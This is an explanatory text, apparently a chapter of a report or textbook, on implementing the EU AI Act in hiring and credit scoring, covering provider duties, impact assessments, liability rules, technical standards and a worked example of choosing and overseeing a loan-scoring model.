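Employers will typically be deployers, as the law firm Freshfields notes, but an employer can become the provider and take on all the supplier's duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, this happens in three situations:

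- The chain puts its own name on a high-risk tool that is already on the market. A contract can allocate the work differently.
- It substantially modifies the tool, for instance by retraining it on the chain's own past hiring decisions in a way the supplier never planned for.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, for instance by using a general office assistant to rank applicants.

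Choosing how many names appear on the shortlist would not make the chain a provider if the supplier had planned for that setting.

After such a change, the original provider no longer counts as the system's provider, but it must help the new one. The Omnibus specified that this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider owes none of this if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The chain that ranks applicants with an office assistant would then have to document and assess a system whose original provider does not have to tell it anything. It could hardly comply, so in practice it must not use the assistant to rank applicants.

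The exemption is fair to a company that never wanted its product used in recruitment, but less fair to an applicant if the company knows from its sales data that hundreds of employers ignore the warning. The Commission plans guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain and on substantial modification, according to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

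### Assessing the effect on fundamental rights

Article 27 requires some deployers to consider who could be harmed before they first use a high-risk system. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, this fundamental rights impact assessment must describe:

- how the deployer will use the system
- for how long and how often
- which groups it is likely to affect
- what specific harm they could suffer
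- how people will oversee it
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints

The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and any deployer that uses AI for credit scoring or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. Critical infrastructure is exempt. A city hospital that uses the CV tool to hire nurses must therefore carry out the assessment, but the supermarket chain does not have to, even if it rejects 50 times as many people with the same software.

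One reason for the distinction is that citizens often cannot choose another authority, whereas the applicant can try another supermarket. But that helps little if several supermarkets use the same tool. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum, so member states may demand more scrutiny. Article 2(11) also allows them to give workers stronger protection against AI used by employers, although it is unclear whether this extends to job applicants.

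On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the AI Office developed the template with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, and the questions follow the list in Article 27. Comments are open until 15 January 2027, and the AI Office is looking for deployers to try the draft on their systems. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it and send the results to the market surveillance authority. The duty starts on 2 December 2027.

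A common form will make it easier for authorities to compare deployers, but also easier for deployers to copy answers. The Omnibus already lets them reuse parts of their data protection assessments. Deployers must send the results to the authority but do not need its approval, so a hospital could identify a serious risk to parents, describe a weak remedy and start using the tool the next day.

### The recruiter as a crumple zone

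The AI Act imposes no personal duties on a recruiter who rejects an applicant with the help of an AI system, and her employer remains responsible for its own duties under the Act. But the log may show that she approved the rejection, and her employer may find it convenient to blame her.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the human operator nearest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure, even if the operator had little control over what happened. This protects the system and the companies behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

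One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the United States. A valve had stuck open, but a control panel light made it appear closed because the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Early accounts nonetheless emphasised operator error. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot switched off, so the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, a skill that automation had given them few chances to practise.

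Operators are sometimes partly to blame. The Uber safety driver who was watching television when her test car killed a pedestrian later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, although the company had asked her to watch a machine for hours and US accident investigators also criticised its weak safety culture and poor supervision of its drivers.

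A fair inquiry into the recruiter's role would ask whether she could have noticed the error and had the time and authority to correct it. If the screen warned her about parental leave and she had ten minutes for each CV, she bears some responsibility. If she saw only a score and had 24 seconds, the fault lies with the managers who set the pace and the supplier who designed the screen. An ordinary log records her click but not her workload, so the chain should also record how much time she had, what the screen showed and whether she had got into trouble for earlier overrides.

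*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that arises before anything goes wrong. It compares the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, because companies and commentators use it to make a system sound safe without saying what the person does or whether their involvement helps. The word "loop" made sense in early robotics, where signals travelled from sensors to a controller and back to the machine, and a person could be part of that circuit. A hiring decision has no such circuit, because no signal returns after the rejection is sent.

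The objection to the metaphor is rather literal, since most readers understand the phrase to mean that a person takes part. The demand for evidence is more important. Wilson and colleagues want people who read such a claim to ask what effect the human has and who has measured it. The paper's argument is conceptual and does not estimate how common humanwashing is, but it is consistent with the experiments in which overseers made results worse. The two problems can also occur together. A chain can advertise its recruiter as a safeguard when it introduces the tool, then blame her when the safeguard fails.

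### Records and answers

Most of the duties in this case produce documents, which provide one kind of accountability because an authority needs records to reconstruct and judge what happened. In an influential 2007 definition, the political scientist Mark Bovens described another kind as a relationship in which someone must explain their conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and may face consequences. Under the AI Act, the forum is usually an authority. The applicant's only part in the relationship is the right to an explanation and the right to complain.

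The retention periods reflect this. The supplier must keep the technical documentation for ten years, but the tool's logs may be kept for only six months. If the applicant learns about the update a year later, the supplier may still have hundreds of pages on the tool's design while no record of her score survives. The chain cannot keep everything, because data protection law requires it to delete applicants' data it no longer needs. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the log until the deadline for a discrimination claim has passed, and longer if someone complains.

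Keeping good records can also discourage honesty. Suppose an engineer at the supplier writes in the risk file that updates might lower scores for parents. The note would help colleagues fix the tool, but it would also help the applicant's lawyer prove that the supplier knew of the risk. A cautious legal department might advise engineers to write less, or the chain not to admit a mistake. Authorities could counter this by treating a frank risk file as a mitigating factor when they set fines, and a suspiciously empty one as a reason to investigate.

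Neither kind of accountability can replace the other. The chain could apologise and interview the woman within a week without knowing what went wrong, and the tool would keep rejecting other parents. The supplier could also produce a perfect report for the authority and correct the tool without ever contacting her. To answer to her, the chain has to reopen her application or compensate her, but the AI Act doesn't require it to do either.

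### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by AI, giving discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment as an example. The directive would have allowed courts to order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Under certain conditions, courts would also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's output, so the victim would not have had to prove that link. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

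The directive might not have helped this applicant anyway. Its preamble excluded cases in which an AI system only advised a person who then made the decision, on the grounds that such harm is no harder to trace than harm from any other human error. The chain could have argued that the recruiter's click put the case outside the directive. Wilson and colleagues note that the exclusion gave companies an incentive to claim that a human was in the loop. They also cite objections that the proposal protected trade secrets better than it protected victims, who still faced a heavy burden of proof.

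### What the revised Product Liability Directive covers

Member states must apply the revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, from 9 December 2026 to products that companies put on the market after that date. A victim must prove that a defective product caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product.

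It also deals with the difficulty of proving what happened inside a complex system. If a victim presents enough facts to make a claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence
- the product breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage
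- an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage

Another presumption applies when the technology is so complex that the victim would have excessive difficulty proving that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage. The victim then only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

Suppose an AI system recommends ten times the right dose of a drug, a doctor approves it and the patient is injured. The doctor's mistake does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient. If a defective language model inside the system caused the error, the patient can generally sue the model's manufacturer as well. For physical injuries, the directive therefore removes much of the legal advantage that a moral crumple zone gives manufacturers.

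Its weakness is the short list of harms that it covers:

| Harm | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Death, physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to private property | Yes, except to the defective product itself |
| Loss of private data, such as deleted family photos | Yes |
| Damage to property used only for business | No |
| Lost income without any of the covered harms | No |
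| Discrimination or a breach of privacy | Not by itself |

The rejected applicant has lost a chance of a better salary and has probably suffered discrimination, but neither is enough for a claim under the directive. If the rejection caused medically recognised depression, she could try to claim for that, but she would have to convince a court that a CV tool that misranks people is unsafe in the directive's sense.

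### Where the applicant can still turn

Her best claim is against the supermarket chain under equality law. In *Dekker* (C-177/88, 1990), the Court of Justice held that an employer that discriminates on grounds of sex is liable even if it was not at fault. The chain therefore cannot defend itself by proving that the model provider caused the problem. It would have to compensate the applicant and then try to recover the money from its supplier under their contract.

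She still needs evidence of discrimination. EU equality law shifts the burden of proof to the employer once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, but the chain and the supplier hold the statistics she would need to do this. In *Meister* (C-415/10, 2012), a rejected applicant asked to see the file of the person who got the job. The Court held that the applicant had no right to the information, but that an employer's complete refusal to provide any could count against it. In the hiring example here, an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act could help the claimant by revealing that parental leave lowered her score, and an equality body could obtain the supplier's test results.

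If the tool had misread a date instead, nobody would have discriminated against her, and she would have to rely mainly on the GDPR, which entitles people to compensation for damage caused by a breach of its rules, including the rule that personal data must be accurate. But she would have to prove her loss. Suppose the five people on the shortlist had equal chances and the job would have paid her €9,000 more in the first year. Even if a court compensated her for the lost chance, she would get €1,800 for that year, which might not pay for the lawyer and the expert she would need.

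## How technical standards turn principles into requirements

The AI Act leaves it to technical standards to specify details such as how many test cases are enough and how quickly a stop button must work. The EU has regulated products this way since 1985, when it began limiting its laws to "essential requirements" and leaving the technical detail to standards bodies. That detail is mostly engineering for lifts and toys, but some of it is ethical for software used to judge people.

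### From a legal duty to a presumption

The standards bodies are CEN and CENELEC, private organisations whose members are national bodies such as Germany's DIN. In 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. The European Commission has asked them for standards in ten areas, including risk management, transparency, human oversight and accuracy. Commission officials attend the committee's meetings and advise on the law, but do not draft the standards or vote on them.

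Only one standard has completed the whole process. EN 18286 covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires of providers.

| Step | Who takes it | Date for EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | European Commission | May 2023, revised June 2025 |
| Drafting | Experts in JTC 21 | Until autumn 2025 |
| Public enquiry | National standards bodies, which collect comments | From autumn 2025 |
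| Adoption | CEN and CENELEC | 12 July 2026 |
| Review and citation in the Official Journal | European Commission | 14 October 2026 |

The last step, citation by the Commission, matters most legally, because following a standard gives a provider no legal advantage until then. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the new standard in July, and the Commission cited the standard in October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. A provider that follows a cited standard gets a presumption of conformity, so an authority has to prove that the provider is breaking the law.

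The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard addresses. If the supplier of the CV tool follows EN 18286, its management procedures are presumed to comply with Article 17, but the screen that recruiters use to oversee the tool is not covered. Even the presumption for Article 17 is open to argument, because the European Commission described the presumption in its 2025 request as covering Articles 9 to 15. The presumption also applies only under the AI Act, so a court hearing a sex discrimination claim can still find that the tool discriminated.

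### Missed deadlines and a faster procedure

The Commission wanted all the standards by April 2025 and then extended the deadline to August 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both dates, according to the European Parliament's research service.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures, described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and the larger working groups would then give final comments. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, the national members would skip their formal vote. The two bodies aimed to have the standards available by the end of 2026.

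In late October 2026, EN 18286 was still the only standard for the AI Act that providers could rely on. The draft standard for human oversight had just finished its comment period, so the final version is unlikely to be ready in 2026. The postponement of the high-risk rules leaves some time, but the Commission must review each standard, which took three months for EN 18286. If CEN and CENELEC adopted the oversight standard in July 2027 and the review took as long, providers could rely on it from October, two months before the rules for recruitment tools apply. That is too late to redesign a product, so providers will have to work from drafts.

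The faster procedure also weakens the public enquiry. When CEN and CENELEC skip the vote, they do not address comments from the enquiry until the next version of the standard. Suppose a disability organisation points out that the required tests ignore applicants who use screen readers. CEN and CENELEC could publish the standard without fixing this, and providers could rely on it for years unless the Commission refused to cite it.

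### What a provider can do without a standard

Standards are voluntary. A provider can meet a requirement in its own way, but Annex IV then requires it to describe its solution in detail in the technical documentation. The provider of a CV-screening tool, for example, might record how it tested the screen recruiters use to oversee the tool, how many errors they caught and why it considered that enough. Its method could be better than the one in the standard, but the provider would have to convince the authority that it was.

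Existing international standards do not always suit the AI Act's purposes. Many companies use ISO/IEC 42001 to manage their AI systems, but the European Commission found it unsuitable for Article 17, partly because it defines risk differently. ISO's management standards define risk broadly as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's objectives, while the Act is concerned with harm to people. If the CV tool unfairly rejects applicants who trained abroad and nobody notices, those applicants are harmed, but the supplier's objectives may not be affected.

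Article 41 also allows the Commission to write "common specifications", which create the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to do so, though it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It might issue guidance to fill the gaps in the meantime, but guidance doesn't create a presumption of conformity.

### Who decides that a risk is acceptable

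The hardest phrase to turn into a technical requirement is "judged to be acceptable", in Article 9 on risk management. A provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, add safeguards against those it cannot eliminate, and inform deployers. The residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must then be judged acceptable.

Article 9 does not specify who judges whether a system's remaining risk is acceptable. In practice the provider decides first, because it runs the risk management system and, for a recruitment tool, also assesses its own compliance. An authority can disagree later, but job applicants, who bear most of the risk, have no say in the decision.

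The article requires providers to test their systems against metrics and probability thresholds they have defined in advance. This stops a provider from lowering a threshold after seeing the results, but the article doesn't set the metrics or thresholds, so the provider still chooses them.

Suppose the supplier can sell one of two versions of its tool, and it tests both on 1,000 well-qualified applicants, 200 of whom trained abroad.

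| Wrongly rejected | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained abroad | 8 of 200 (4%) | 24 of 200 (12%) |
| Trained in the EU | 32 of 800 (4%) | 6 of 800 (0.75%) |
| Total | 40 | 30 |

Version B makes fewer mistakes, but a good applicant who trained abroad is 16 times as likely to be wrongly rejected as a good applicant who trained in the EU. Whether its residual risk is more acceptable than version A's depends on how much unfairness is worth accepting to spare ten people a wrong rejection. An engineer can put a weight on fairness and calculate an answer, but choosing the weight is an ethical decision. A standard that required suppliers to minimise the total error rate would favour version B and make that ethical decision look purely technical.

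A standard can let the company decide what level of risk is acceptable. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk but does not prescribe the levels. This works reasonably well in medicine, where the patient who bears the risk usually also gets the benefit, and a doctor can compare the two. In recruitment, by contrast, the employer gets most of the benefit from faster screening, while rejected applicants bear the harm.

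A standard could instead set a number, such as a rule that a tool must select women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. But a number alone cannot determine whether a tool discriminates indirectly, which also depends on whether the employer can justify the criterion that disadvantages women. Suppose two warehouses each select women at 85% of the men's rate. One requires a forklift licence, which the job needs and fewer women hold. The other uses a tool that penalises career breaks for no good reason. Both pass the 80% test, but the second is probably breaking the law. An employer could also fail the test and still be able to justify its results.

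Numerical thresholds are more useful as triggers for investigation. A standard could require a supplier to investigate whenever the women's rate falls below 90% of the men's, and to record either a justification or a correction. It could also set a minimum number of applicants for the test, so that a supplier could not declare its tool fair after trying it on 20 people.

Under the checklist the European Commission uses to review standards, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, have reproducible tests, and avoid interpreting the law. It is difficult to see how a standard on acceptable risk could avoid both arbitrary choices and legal interpretation. If it fixes the level of acceptable risk, it interprets Article 9, and if it lets each provider choose a level, it leaves room for arbitrary choices.

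### The dispute over private standard-setters

The legal scholars Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (2024) that standards bodies cannot avoid ethical questions when they write standards on matters such as fairness. The bodies lack the democratic legitimacy to answer these questions themselves, but standards limited to what everyone already agrees on create a false sense of safety and leave the hard questions to developers and users. In *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Galvagna also doubts that standards bodies have the expertise or legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights.

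Critics also object to who takes part. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of JTC 21, of whom 55% represented companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society (Euronews, 2025). The Commission replied with a March 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the committee's experts.

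The two counts used different categories and methods, so they may not contradict each other. A consultant might count as business in the first and as independent in the second. Outsiders cannot easily check either figure, because the official membership list gives no employers and the survey results are behind a login. The committee's code of conduct also forbids participants from revealing who said what, and its working documents are not public.

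Two judgments by the Court of Justice make this secrecy matter more. In *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14, 2016), the Court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P, 2024), two non-profit organisations sought free access to toy safety standards, which the standards bodies normally sell, and the Court held that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure. By the same reasoning, anyone should now be able to request EN 18286 from the Commission. The Commission argues that drafts and minutes are different because they have no legal effect. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) points out that the Court has not ruled on that question.

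Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration because the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and meaningfully reviews their work. She still encouraged the Commission to push the bodies to be more transparent and made several suggestions. Her office published the outcome on 27 November as *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*.

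The Commission's first defence is that officials and campaigners seldom know how to test a neural network for robustness, and the people who do mostly work for companies. Anyone can comment during the public enquiry. The Commission can refuse to cite a bad standard, and member states and the European Parliament can object to one it has cited. In its February 2025 review, about a dozen officials examined all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

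Small companies have the most to gain from legal certainty. A supplier with 30 employees cannot pay lawyers to work out what "effective" oversight means, but it can follow a standard's list of steps and rely on the presumption of conformity. An association of small businesses leads the working group drafting standards on risk management and quality management. The EU also funds groups that represent weaker interests in standards work across all fields. The consumer organisation ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year, and the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000. However, the Commission acknowledges that such groups still struggle with the cost and length of the process.

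Engineers' expertise is a good reason to let them decide how to measure a tool's error rate for people who trained abroad, but not how high that rate may be, since a software engineer knows no more about what rate is acceptable than a judge or a job applicant. The Commission's review only partly addresses this problem, because the Commission says it may not interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard follows the law and the proper procedure. If a committee presented a threshold for unfairness as a technical matter, the threshold might not get the closer examination it needs.

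The defence of secrecy is even weaker. Corporate Europe Observatory wants rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objects that this would exclude AI companies and deprive the committee of their knowledge. That is a fair objection to banning conflicts of interest, but not to disclosing them. An engineer from a company that sells recruitment software could still help write the standard if the public knew who employed her.

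Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt propose that standards should specify minimum tests and require companies to publish the results, so that people with legitimate authority can make the ethical decisions in each context. The supplier would then have to publish the table comparing versions A and B. A city hospital could consult its staff and choose version A. A private employer might still choose version B without giving applicants a vote, but the applicants and the authority would at least know which version it had chosen.

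### Checklists and tests of human oversight

A standard also has to specify what counts as proof of compliance. The 2025 paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* contrasts simple checklists, which may be ineffective, with empirical tests, which take a lot of resources and have to suit many different workplaces.

An auditor with a checklist could examine the CV tool in a morning, checking whether a recruiter can reverse a rejection, whether the instructions explain automation bias, and whether the supplier has specified training. Two auditors would usually give the same answers, and a small supplier could afford the audit. But the tool would pass even if every recruiter who used it had 24 seconds per applicant and never pressed the override button.

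An empirical test would measure what recruiters do. Suppose the standard required them to catch at least 60% of the tool's errors, and the supplier planted 20 errors in a set of test applications. If the recruiters caught 14, their measured rate would be 70%, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be from 48% to 85%. If they caught 140 of 200, the range would narrow to between 63% and 76%, which is enough to pass because the whole range is above 60%.

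In the larger test, if one application in ten contains an error, the recruiters have to read 2,000 applications to encounter 200 errors, which takes about 133 hours at four minutes per application. The supplier could save time by planting an error in every second application, but people are more vigilant when errors are common, so the result would make the tool look better than it is.

| | Checklist | Empirical test |
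|---|---|---|
| What it can reveal | A missing function, instruction or log | How many errors people catch and how many correct results they overturn |
| What it would miss | Whether people have the time and confidence to use the functions | Kinds of error that nobody planted, and duties unrelated to performance, such as keeping logs |
| How a company could cheat | By writing procedures that nobody follows | By planting obvious errors or choosing its best recruiters |
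| When the result goes out of date | When the functions or documents change | When the model, the staff or the workload changes |

The Commission's review criteria favour standards written as checklists, because the criteria call for requirements on a product's design and properties rather than on a company's competence or resources. The share of a hiring tool's errors that a recruiter catches depends on the tool, her training and her manager's targets, so a supplier cannot guarantee that its customers will get the same result.

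The standard could require the supplier to test the tool under fixed conditions, with a set number of planted errors, a realistic time limit and recruiters from outside the company, and to report those conditions in the instructions. The supermarket chain could then repeat a shorter test with its own staff. If the supplier's testers had four minutes per CV but the chain allows its staff 24 seconds, the chain could not rely on the supplier's result.

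Setting the pass mark would still require a value judgement. Even a rule that oversight must remove more errors than it adds counts wrongly rejecting a good applicant as no worse than wrongly shortlisting a weak one.

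## Resolving the conflicts in practice for a credit-scoring system

No standard specifies how much accuracy a provider should give up for a clearer explanation, or how many decisions a person should review, so each company has to settle these questions for its own system. Suppose a lender receives 100,000 consumer loan applications a year and approves 60,000. It built the scoring software it uses, so it is both provider and deployer. The lender and its figures are invented, but most developers could make the decisions in the same order: the risk class, the model, the explanation, the oversight, and finally whether to use the system at all.

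### Whether the system is high-risk

Point 5(b) of Annex III lists AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score. Scoring people for consumer loans is one of the European Commission's examples. The software also profiles applicants, which rules out the exceptions in Article 6(3). The system is therefore high-risk, and because it scores credit, Article 27 also requires the lender to assess its effect on fundamental rights.

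The lender could not easily avoid the high-risk classification by narrowing its business. The Commission's draft guidelines limit point 5(b) to essential private services, which include ordinary loans, mortgages and credit card limits but not premium credit cards or loans for leisure and travel. Software intended for both essential and non-essential loans is high-risk. If the lender claimed that its software scored only holiday loans, it would have to show this to the supervisory authority.

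Several of the lender's other tools are not high-risk, including a chatbot that helps people fill in the application form, software that values collateral, and a tool that manages complaints about refusals. A separate system that sets interest rates is not high-risk either, even if it uses the credit score, but a system that both calculates the score and sets the rate is.

The exception for fraud detection is the most troubling. A tool that detects forged payslips stays outside point 5(b) even if the lender uses its output to assess creditworthiness. If it mistakes a genuine payslip for a forgery, the applicant may be refused the loan because of a tool that nobody had to design for human oversight. The lender should treat a fraud warning like any other reason for refusal by having a person check it and telling the applicant about it, unless telling them would help an actual fraudster.

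### Choosing the model

The lender has two candidate models, and either would approve 60,000 people. With the opaque model, 4.0% of borrowers (2,400 people) would default. With the interpretable one, an additive model, 4.2% (2,520) would default. The 120 additional defaults would cost the lender €360,000 a year, at €3,000 each.

This also harms applicants. Another 120 borrowers get into serious financial trouble, and because the number of loans is the same, 120 people who would have repaid do not get a loan.

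The opaque model's disadvantage is that its explanations may be wrong. The lender tests each explanation by changing the fact given as the main reason and running the model again. If the main reason is wrong for 5% of the 40,000 refusals a year, the lender would misinform 2,000 people. One of them might spend a year paying off her credit card and then be refused again, because the real obstacle was her short time in her job.

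The interpretable model avoids this at a cost of €180 per person (€360,000 / 2,000). If managers see that figure before deciding how much is too much, they can easily choose a limit that favours the model they already prefer. They should set the largest acceptable loss of accuracy before comparing the models. Medical researchers do this when they test whether a safer drug works nearly as well as the standard one, and they call the limit a non-inferiority margin.

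The lender can work out its margin from what a correct reason is worth. A small pilot suggests that about 2,000 people a year would get a wrong reason from the opaque model. After consulting its complaints staff and a consumer organisation, the lender decides that it would pay up to €270 to prevent each case:

margin = (people misinformed × value per person) / (cost per default × number of loans)

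margin = (2,000 × €270) / (€3,000 × 60,000) = 0.3%

The lender will therefore accept the interpretable model if it raises the default rate by no more than 0.3 percentage points, or 180 defaults.

The measured difference of 120 defaults is below the limit of 180, but it may understate the true difference by chance. Most applicants get the same decision from both models, so the difference comes from those on whom the models disagree. Suppose each model approves 5,000 people whom the other refuses, and 400 of the opaque model's 5,000 default, compared with 520 of the interpretable model's. The true difference could then plausibly be between 63 and 177 defaults. That whole range is below the limit, so the interpretable model narrowly passes.

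The €270 figure is a value judgement, and a critic could call it arbitrary, but a lender that refuses to name a figure still makes such a judgement. If it chose the opaque model to save €360,000, it would in effect be valuing a correct reason at less than €180. A written figure at least lets an authority or a consumer group dispute it.

The answer also depends on how accurate the explanations are. At €270 per person, the interpretable model is worth its cost only if it spares at least 1,333 people a wrong reason, which is 3.3% of refusals. If better software cut the opaque model's wrong reasons to 1% of refusals, the interpretable model would no longer be worth its cost. The lender would still have to find and correct the 400 wrong letters, because a false explanation breaches the GDPR however little it costs the lender.

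### The letter to a refused applicant

The lender has to explain refusals even before Article 86 of the AI Act takes effect in December 2027. Member states have had to apply the revised Consumer Credit Directive (EU) 2023/2225 since 20 November 2026. It entitles people to a clear explanation on request whenever a lender's assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing of their data. They can also give their own view and ask for a review. Unlike the GDPR right, this one applies even when the decision is not fully automated.

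More detail does not always make an explanation more useful. In *Credit where credit is due* (2025), the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) describes its online experiment on different ways of explaining credit decisions. Participants judged whether a decision contained an error in the data or in the algorithm's logic. People who saw an overview of the data available to the algorithm were worse at spotting wrong data but better at challenging flawed logic, according to Financial Institutions News' *FCA researches explanations to consumers on AI outputs* (2025).

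The lender can respond to this by putting only the few figures that mattered most in the letter and sending the full list to anyone who asks. Suppose an applicant in March 2028 starts with 620 points, loses 45 and 22, and gains 18, which gives her 571. The lender could write:

> We are sorry that we cannot offer you the €8,000 loan you applied for on 3 March.
>
> Our software gave your application 571 points, and we normally lend to people with at least 600. A credit officer then read your application and agreed with the refusal, because none of your current loans ends this year.
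>
> Two facts lowered your score the most. You spend 48% of your income on loan repayments (minus 45 points), and you have been in your job for seven months (minus 22 points). You have paid your bills on time for three years, which added 18 points.
>
> If your repayments were 30% of your income and nothing else changed, you would have 606 points.
>
> Please check the figures we used: monthly income €2,500, monthly loan repayments €1,200, job started on 1 August 2027.
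>
> If any of them is wrong, or if there is something we should know about your situation, you can call Anna Berger on the number above. A different credit officer, who can change the decision, will review your application for free within ten working days. You can also complain to the data protection authority.

The letter covers the officer's reason as well as the software's, since both contributed to the decision. The counterfactual concerns something the applicant can change, and she can check the three figures against her own papers. The lender should send such a letter to everyone it refuses, because people who get no reasons may not realise there is anything to ask about.

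The lender should also test the letter before using it. The FCA advises testing people's decisions in the relevant context and not relying only on what they say about an explanation. The lender could give 400 volunteers an invented applicant's papers and a letter, with a wrong job start date in half of the letters. If few of the volunteers who receive the wrong date notice it, the letter does not work, even if most of them call it clear.

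### Which refusals a person should review

Of the 40,000 refusals, 10,000 are borderline, with scores just below the limit, and 30,000 are clear. A refusal counts as wrong here if a thorough check with correct and complete data would have put the applicant within the lender's limit. A refusal is not wrong just because the applicant would have repaid. If a lender turns down 100 people who each have a 15% risk of default, about 85 would have repaid, but the refusals may still be consistent with its policy.

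Suppose 20% of the borderline refusals and 3% of the clear ones are wrong. Reviewers correct 60% of the wrong refusals they see and overturn 10% of the right ones. At ten minutes per case, the lender can expect these results:

| | No review | Review of borderline refusals | Review of all refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals that remain | 2,900 | 1,700 | 1,160 |
| Right refusals overturned | 0 | 800 | 3,710 |
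| Total wrong outcomes | 2,900 | 2,500 | 4,870 |
| Reviewers' time | 0 hours | about 1,670 hours | about 6,670 hours |

Reviewing only the borderline refusals gives the fewest wrong outcomes. These reviewers reduce errors only where more than about 14% of refusals are wrong, which is true of the borderline cases but not the clear ones.

Reviewing all refusals leaves the fewest people wrongly without a loan, so an applicants' group could use the same table to argue for it. But compared with the borderline review, it corrects only 540 more wrong refusals and overturns 2,910 more correct ones. It would be worthwhile only if a wrong refusal were more than 5.4 times as harmful as a loan to someone above the risk limit. If 20% of those 2,910 people defaulted, 582 borrowers would be in financial trouble and the lender would lose about €1.7 million. For consumer loans, that harm outweighs the benefit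 of correcting 540 more refusals.

The borderline review also has such costs. Reviewers wrongly overturn 800 refusals, and if 20% of those applicants default, the lender loses €480,000. The benefit disappears if reviewers overturn 15% of correct refusals instead of 10%, so the lender has to keep measuring how often they do this.

No person takes part in the 30,000 clear refusals, so the lender needs one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR. The exception for contractual necessity may not apply, because about three full-time employees could read all the clear cases, but reading them would make the decisions worse on average. The lender can avoid this conflict by asking for consent in the application form and offering a decision by a credit officer to anyone who declines. Consent is more credible here than in recruitment, as long as people who decline wait only a few days longer and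 get the same terms.

Anyone who contests a refusal should get a review, however clear the case looked. Suppose 1,000 people with clear refusals contest them, and 300 of them are right. If reviewers correct 180 of those 300 refusals and wrongly overturn 70 of the other 700, the number of wrong outcomes falls by 110, from 2,500 to 2,390. These reviews take about 167 hours, or one and a half hours per net error avoided, compared with more than four hours for the borderline review.

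### Finding errors among people who never got a loan

The lender knows how many of its borrowers default, but it cannot know whether someone it refused would have repaid. Wrong refusals therefore do not appear in its accounts, and they can persist. If the software refuses almost everyone who has recently moved to the country, the lender never collects the repayment records that could show the software is wrong.

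The same gap affects the choice of model. To compare the two models fairly, the lender needs outcomes for everyone either model would approve, including people it turned down under its current process.

It has several ways to estimate the missing errors, each with a weakness:

- It can lend to a random sample of borderline applicants whom it would normally refuse. This gives the most direct evidence, but some of them will default, and the Consumer Credit Directive allows a loan only if the assessment indicates that the person is likely to repay. The lender can therefore include only people who still meet that legal test.
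- Experienced credit officers can reassess a random sample of refusals from scratch, with full documents and without seeing the score. This puts no one in debt, but the officers make mistakes too.
- A credit agency may have records of how refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders. People who found a loan elsewhere are probably safer borrowers than those who did not, so the records make the refusals look worse than they were. The lender also needs a legal basis for using this data.
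- Statisticians can extrapolate from approved applicants to refused ones with similar characteristics. This is cheap, but it assumes that the two groups differ only in ways that the data records.

Contested refusals are a poor guide to the overall error rate, because people are more likely to complain when they have a good case.

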